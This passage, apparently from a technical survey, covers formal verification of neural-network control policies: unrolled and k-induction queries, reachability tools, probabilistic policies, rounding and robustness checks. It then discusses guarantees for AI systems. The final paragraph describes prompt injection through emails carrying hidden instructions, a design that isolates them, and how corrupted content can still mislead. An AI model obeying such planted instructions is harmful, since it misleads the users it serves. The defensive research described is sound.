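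The extra work can be worthwhile because a proof about any five consecutive states also rules out every longer cycle. In a search for a longer cycle, five of the copies are enough for a contradiction, but the solver has no information about which copies matter, so it may split on many phases in the others. This is one way a cycle search at k = 9 could run for 24 hours without an answer while a k-induction query at k = 5 finishes.

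The difference between the two times is less striking than it looks. If the solver used all six cores for 4.5 hours, it used 27 core-hours, slightly more than the single-threaded search, which stopped after 24 hours. whiRL 2.0 also added methods for tightening bounds. And if the published proof contains the encoding mistake that Yang and colleagues report, the solver may have spent the 4.5 hours on a different query from the intended one.

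### Reusing the work from earlier steps

A bounded search usually starts with a short horizon and then extends it. Each new query contains all the copies from the previous one, so a solver that starts from scratch repeats most of its work.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, measured how much computation this repetition can take. Their method divides the input space of a ReLU network into regions where each ReLU stays either active or inactive. Within each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant. To find all possible outputs for a region, the method computes the outputs at the region's corners and takes their convex hull.

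If the environment is also linear, the same calculation gives the exact set of possible next states. The method checks this set for unsafe states and uses it as the starting point for the next step. It needs to divide the network's input space only once, and it can skip states it already covered at an earlier step.

The comparison of this method with Reluplex used three controllers from earlier research, with piecewise-linear units in place of the smooth tanh units. Reluplex needed a new query for each horizon. The table shows how many steps each method checked within one hour.

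| Controller | Symbolic method | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (found a violation) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum had to stay nearly upright and move slowly, and the controller first broke this requirement at step 51. A bounded search that stopped at 50 steps would have missed this violation. The symbolic method found it after about 30 minutes.

All three controllers have only two state variables, which keeps the number of regions manageable. Sotoudeh and Thakur found about 31,000 to 39,000 regions for two-dimensional slices of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and computed them in 10 to 13 seconds. The network has at least 250 ReLUs, so in the worst case there are at least 2²⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The number of regions can grow very quickly in higher dimensions, and their method could not have handled Aurora's 30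 inputs.

The comparison is also old, and newer solvers don't have to repeat as much work. For example, the addition to Marabou that records impossible combinations of phases could reuse some of them at the next horizon.

### Following sets of states

A verifier can also avoid unrolling by tracking a set of possible states, as in the unsuccessful reachability attempts for the docking spacecraft. At each step, it bounds the network's outputs for the current set, applies the equations of motion and encloses the result in a new set. The number of network evaluations grows only linearly with the number of steps, as long as the verifier does not have to split the sets.

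However, the error accumulates. Suppose a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step. If the possible states start in an upright square, they always fill a square of the same size, although it may be tilted. A verifier that can use only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a box about 1.41 times as wide. At the next step it rotates that whole box, including the corners that no real state can reach, and encloses the result in a still larger box. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true square, and after 40 steps it is about a million times as wide. An unrolled query avoids this error because it keeps the exact relationship between each state and the next.

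Modern tools use more flexible shapes, which can tilt or have curved edges. Researchers compare these tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for systems with neural controllers. The table shows some of the results for CORA, one of the four tools that took part. The numbers of steps are calculated from the length of the run and the time between decisions.

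| System | Steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | proved | 3 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 50 | proved | 33 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 500 | proved for a smaller set of starting states | 227 seconds |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 30 | proved | 412 seconds |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | proved | 2 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no answer | 95 seconds |

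The quadrotor's network has 192 hidden units, so unrolling it for 50 steps would take 9,600 units, about three times as many as Pensieve's largest query. CORA also followed the cart and pole for 500 steps, far more than in any unrolled query for the agents above.

These proofs cover small sets of starting states. For the cart and pole, CORA reduced the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. A good balancing controller also makes long proofs easier because it pulls nearby states toward the same point. The set of states shrinks over time, and much of the accumulated error can shrink with it.

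The docking spacecraft has no such advantage during the benchmark's 40 seconds. It starts 70 to 106 meters from the chief along each axis, with a velocity between -0.28 and 0.28 meters per second along each axis. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew uncontrollably.

The requirement also leaves almost no room for error. At the nearest starting point, the speed limit is about 0.403 meters per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is about 0.396, so a set that overestimates the speed there by 0.008 includes a violation. The docking certificates covered only starting positions within 11 meters along each axis.

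Training can also reduce the error. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other, for which it had to split the set of starting states repeatedly to get a proof.

### What faster verifiers have changed

If each extra step multiplies the running time by a constant factor, a faster solver can prove only a few more steps, but a better encoding can reduce the factor itself. In the lunar lander experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the running time of RNSVerify, which unrolls the whole history again for every decision, grew by a factor of about 4.4 per step between three and five steps. Carrying the hidden state forward reduced the factor to about 1.9 between five and ten steps, and the 2025 method, which also computes bounds in advance, reduced it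 to about 1.6.

If each added step multiplies the solving time by 4.4, a solver 100 times faster could check about three more steps in the same time. If the factor is 1.6, it could check about ten more. These factors come from one small policy and may not stay constant over longer runs.

Several developers have adapted fast single-decision verifiers to sequences. CROWN-Reach, another tool in the 2026 competition, extends α,β-CROWN to controllers in a feedback loop. It bounds the network's outputs with linear functions of the state and combines them with polynomial approximations of the system's motion. This preserves some of the relationship between the state and the action, which separate ranges for each would lose. If the resulting set is too large, CROWN-Reach splits the starting states and processes the parts in parallel, using a GPU for the network.

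Progress on the shared benchmarks has been modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports results comparable to those of 2024, with slightly shorter times for two of the five tools on some benchmarks. In 2026, JuliaReach became notably faster on some of the same benchmarks after its developers reworked its libraries. Neither change shows how the tools would perform on a cycle search for Aurora, which requires two distant states to be exactly equal.

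Progress on such queries is hard to measure without standardized benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues attribute the lack of them to the difficulty of modeling environments, uncertainty and requirements over time. ARCH-COMP has used the same 12 benchmarks for three years, but all 12 concern physical systems with known equations of motion and requirements that apply only for a fixed time. Many of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller rather than by reinforcement learning. None of the benchmarks resembles Aurora, whose environment has no exact model and whose requirements apply to endless runs.

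Results on shared benchmarks aren't always comparable. In the 2025 competition, the tool immrax modeled the controller as updating its action continuously, while the other tools held each action fixed until the next decision. This difference changed the results on two benchmarks.

The whiRL queries would be a good starting point for a benchmark with less predictable environments, because the code and networks are public. The organizers would have to specify the trained network, the transition relation, the exact input ranges and the requirement. Otherwise, two teams could get different correct results because they used different networks or ranges, as may have happened with Aurora's behavior on a clear link.

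## What a proof says about the deployed agent

An UNSAT answer applies only to the network, transition relation, input ranges and requirement in the query, and any of these may fail to match conditions in deployment. The environment can behave in ways the transition relation forbids, the agent may choose actions at random, and it computes with rounded numbers. The requirement may also leave out the failure that matters.

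### The environment

Aurora's transition relation allows any traffic statistics to follow any action. A proof therefore needs no assumptions about cables, queues or other senders, and it holds on any link while the statistics stay within the query's ranges. But few useful requirements hold for every possible sequence of statistics.

Pensieve's queries assume particular conditions. For example, the k-induction proof covers download times of 4.0 and 4.1 seconds but not 4.05, so it doesn't apply to most real sessions.

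The Turtlebot's geometric rule is more precise, but its errors can be more dangerous. It assumes that every turn is exactly 30 degrees and that nothing else moves. If a wheel slips or a person walks past, the next readings may violate the rule. The robot could then get stuck turning even though all its loop queries returned UNSAT.

An engineer can catch some of these errors while the agent runs, by testing each observed transition against the relation and switching to a simple fallback when a transition doesn't fit. The underlying problem, which Marzari and colleagues list as open, is whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy in one environment, or a whole set of possible environments.

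### Enclosing curved dynamics

Many physical systems follow known equations that a verifier for ReLU networks can't accept, because they contain sines or products of variables. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, enclose each curved function between two piecewise-linear ones. One of their examples is a pendulum with angle θ from the vertical, angular velocity ω and motor torque u. With their constants and a time step of 0.1, the equations are

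$$\theta' = \theta + 0.1\,\omega, \qquad \omega' = \omega + 0.2\sin\theta + 0.8\,u$$

OVERT replaces sin θ with a new variable v and adds constraints that keep v close to the sine. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 radian, where the sine curve bends downwards. A straight line between the curve's endpoints then stays below it, and any tangent stays above it:

$$0.841\,\theta \;\le\; v \;\le\; 0.041+0.878\,\theta$$

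The lower line is up to 0.060 below the curve. Two shorter lines that meet on the curve fit better, and OVERT places the meeting point to minimize the area between the lines and the curve. Here that point is θ = 0.571, where the curve has the same slope as the original line. This reduces the largest gap to 0.016.

For products, OVERT shifts the variables to make them positive and uses the identity xy = exp(log x + log y). This leaves only sums and functions of one variable, and OVERT can enclose each of those functions as before.

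The bounds hold only over a limited range, so the method first computes a box containing every possible state at each step. It then unrolls the policy and the enclosed equations together and passes the result to a mixed-integer solver. An UNSAT answer also holds for the true sine, because the true value always satisfies the constraints on v.

Sidrane and colleagues proved in this way that a policy with two layers of 25 units keeps the pendulum's angle above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. They kept the relative error of the enclosures below 2%. Extra line segments slowed the solver much less than extra ReLUs in the policy did, so there is usually little reason to model known equations very loosely.

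The enclosure doesn't cover the error from dividing time into steps. If the pendulum starts at rest at 1 radian with no torque, the equations above leave the angle at exactly 1 after one step, while under the original differential equation it would reach about 1.008. A proof about the stepped equations applies to the continuous motion only if someone also bounds this difference.

### Random actions

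Researchers who replace a probabilistic policy with its most likely action in each state miss any event that requires a less likely action. How much this matters depends on the task. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked three policies both ways. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the probability of ever being hit was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 for the actual policy. In the other two environments, a road crossing and a grid with moving obstacles, the main safety results agreed to two decimal places.

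The method starts at the initial state and runs the network in every state the agent can reach to get its action probabilities. It multiplies these by the environment's transition probabilities. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, then moving up contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching that state next. A model checker then computes the exact probability of a collision. The network can be any size because the method only evaluates it, but the states and actions must be discrete and few enough to list. In Crazy Climber, allowing every possible action raised the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960.

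The collision probability of 1 may be less serious than it sounds, because the query had no time limit. A policy that makes a fatal move once in 1,000 steps will eventually make one, but it would survive a 100-step run about 90% of the time.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous states and do set a time limit. They group states into regions and use mixed-integer programming to bound the probability of each action across a region. A model checker then assumes the worst probabilities within those bounds. For any state s in a region R, the result satisfies

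$$\Pr_s(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \Pr^{\max}_R(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps})$$

The toy agent shows the difference from an ordinary proof. It starts with x at 2 or below, and one "high" action takes it to a bad state. Suppose it now picks high with probability 3% when x is between 1.5 and 2, and 1% when x is at most 1.5. Its most likely action is always low, so a deterministic query returns UNSAT at every horizon. If a single region covers x from 0 to 2, the worst case is 3% at every step, and the probability of reaching a bad state within ten steps is at most 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

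But the low action never leads above 1.5, so the 3% can apply only once. Splitting the region at 1.5 reduces the bound to 1 − 0.97 · 0.99⁹, or about 11%. Bacci and Parker automate such splits by sampling the policy's probabilities and dividing regions where they vary. The guarantee is weaker than an UNSAT result, but it applies to the policy that actually runs. It needs a model of the environment and covers only a fixed number of steps.

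None of this is necessary if the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, which is common practice for computer systems according to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. In the same paper, however, Aurora's sender draws its action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network outputs only the mean. If the mean is 0.1, a proof based only on the mean would count the action as an increase in sending rate, but the real sender would slow down 42% of the time.

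### The network that actually runs

Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's tanh units with ReLUs and retrained it, so their proof is about a different network. Enclosing the original units between bounds would keep the proof about the original network, and the only drawback would be more spurious counterexamples. OVERT can bound tanh as well as sines, but its bounds can be loose. In one of the OVERT paper's examples, with two line segments on each side of zero, the upper bound at 0.794 is also 0.794, while tanh is actually 0.661 there. Errors of that size in 48 units could easily prevent the verifier from proving a true property, so a useful query would need more segments and more computation.

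Rounding is a subtler problem. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore run slightly different versions of the same network.

Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own calculations. When Sidrane and colleagues ran another tool, NNV, on the pendulum, the sets of possible states it computed grew to a width of around a million. From step 21 they no longer contained the true states, and by step 24 they had collapsed into lines. Such sets could easily miss an unsafe state that the pendulum reaches. Sidrane and colleagues suspect numerical errors. However, they had adapted NNV to discrete time, so the fault may lie in their adaptation.

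OVERT moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount, so that a rounding error in the bound is unlikely to cut off part of the true curve. When it computes a set of states, it also uses the solver's guaranteed outer limit instead of the best solution found, which can only make the set larger. Neither precaution covers the deployed network, whose outputs may still differ slightly from those in the query.

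A margin in the requirement can account for that difference. Aurora's counterexample under heavy loss has an output of exactly 0. A rounding error could turn this into −10⁻⁸, which satisfies the requirement to slow down but has no practical effect. An engineer can make the proof robust by widening the definition of unwanted behavior, for example by counting any output above −0.01 as a failure. The margin in the Turtlebot queries narrows that definition instead.

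### Comparing two decisions over wide ranges

Even a perfect model is of little use if the requirement covers the wrong inputs. diffRL, the tool in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, doesn't need the user to pick a concrete input or the action to compare against. It runs two copies of a policy π on an input x and a slightly shifted input x + s, and checks that

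$$f\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\big)\le d$$

for every x in a wide range and every permitted shift s. If f is the size of the difference between the two actions, the requirement is robustness: a small change in the input must not cause a large change in the action. If f measures change in one direction, the requirement is monotonicity, such as "more throughput must not lead to a much lower bitrate".

Because the policy takes the action with the highest output, diffRL makes a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six bitrates, and a drop of three or more levels counts as a failure, so there are six forbidden pairs. Each pair becomes an ordinary query in which the higher bitrate has the highest output in the first copy of the network and the lower bitrate has the highest output in the second. If all six queries are UNSAT, the requirement holds.

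diffRL sent its queries to up to three solvers, each with a limit of ten minutes. For Pensieve, they settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, and left many more open at 100%. Violations became rarer as training progressed, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training. Halving the width of the layers left the reward almost unchanged and reduced the number of unanswered queries by about 45%.

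The most alarming counterexample concerns CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. On a quiet network, the policy assigned one group 3 of the 30 available units. When the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, shifted by at most 0.001, it assigned the same group 29. Ordinary measurement noise could be larger than that shift. Adding a layer didn't reliably help. With 15 units to assign, the deeper policy had many more violations than the shallower one.

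For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three requirements over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, the mixed-integer solver found violations of all three, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on all three. An engineer using only Marabou or only α,β-CROWN might have blamed the timeouts on a lack of computing power, without learning that the agent violated every requirement.

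This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the middle 70% of each input's range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input space's volume. The excluded inputs include the extremes, where a congestion controller's behavior matters most.

The paper calls earlier requirements "point properties". That label is too harsh for whiRL's Aurora queries, especially those about heavy loss, where all 30 inputs vary. It fits the queries about DeepRM and the later k-induction proof for Pensieve much better.

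diffRL's requirements can't replace the earlier ones, though. As with Canopy, a policy can satisfy them without doing anything useful, and the paper acknowledges that a constant output is enough. whiRL's query about heavy loss would immediately catch a version of Aurora that always sped up, so a sensible test suite would include both kinds.

### From small policies to advanced AI

Even the larger Pensieve network in the diffRL study has only 103,174 parameters, while large language models have billions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

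*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless makes formal guarantees the goal for advanced systems. Its framework combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The cases above have the same parts on a small scale, with the transition relation as the world model.

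Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve biology, human behavior and other things nobody has complete rules for. Dickson argued that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to derive a strong guarantee.

The framework contains a partial answer, since a world model can include uncertainty and doesn't need to describe everything. Aurora's transition relation is sound without any theory of the internet, but a model this loose can be used to prove only modest requirements. A requirement such as "never manipulate the user" would need a model of the user, and Dickson's objection seems very strong in that case. The objection is weaker for a narrow interface, such as a program that may write to only one folder.

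Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are a separate obstacle. Marzari and colleagues list them as an open problem for verifying policies. Attention and softmax aren't piecewise linear, and a transformer's decision can depend on a history of any length. Their 2026 comparison of tools has only one entry for transformers, which covers single decisions, and they mark it as not ready for reinforcement learning.

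Guarantees for systems that include a language model have therefore tended to cover the software around the model or the things it produces. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* verifies the docking controllers that a language model proposes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model produced them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) protects an agent that reads untrusted text, such as emails containing hidden instructions. One model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any of that text. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks tool calls that break a security policy. The hidden instructions can't add new steps to the program, however the language model responds to them. They can still corrupt the content the program handles, so an agent that summarizes a malicious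 email may follow every rule and still give the user a false summary.
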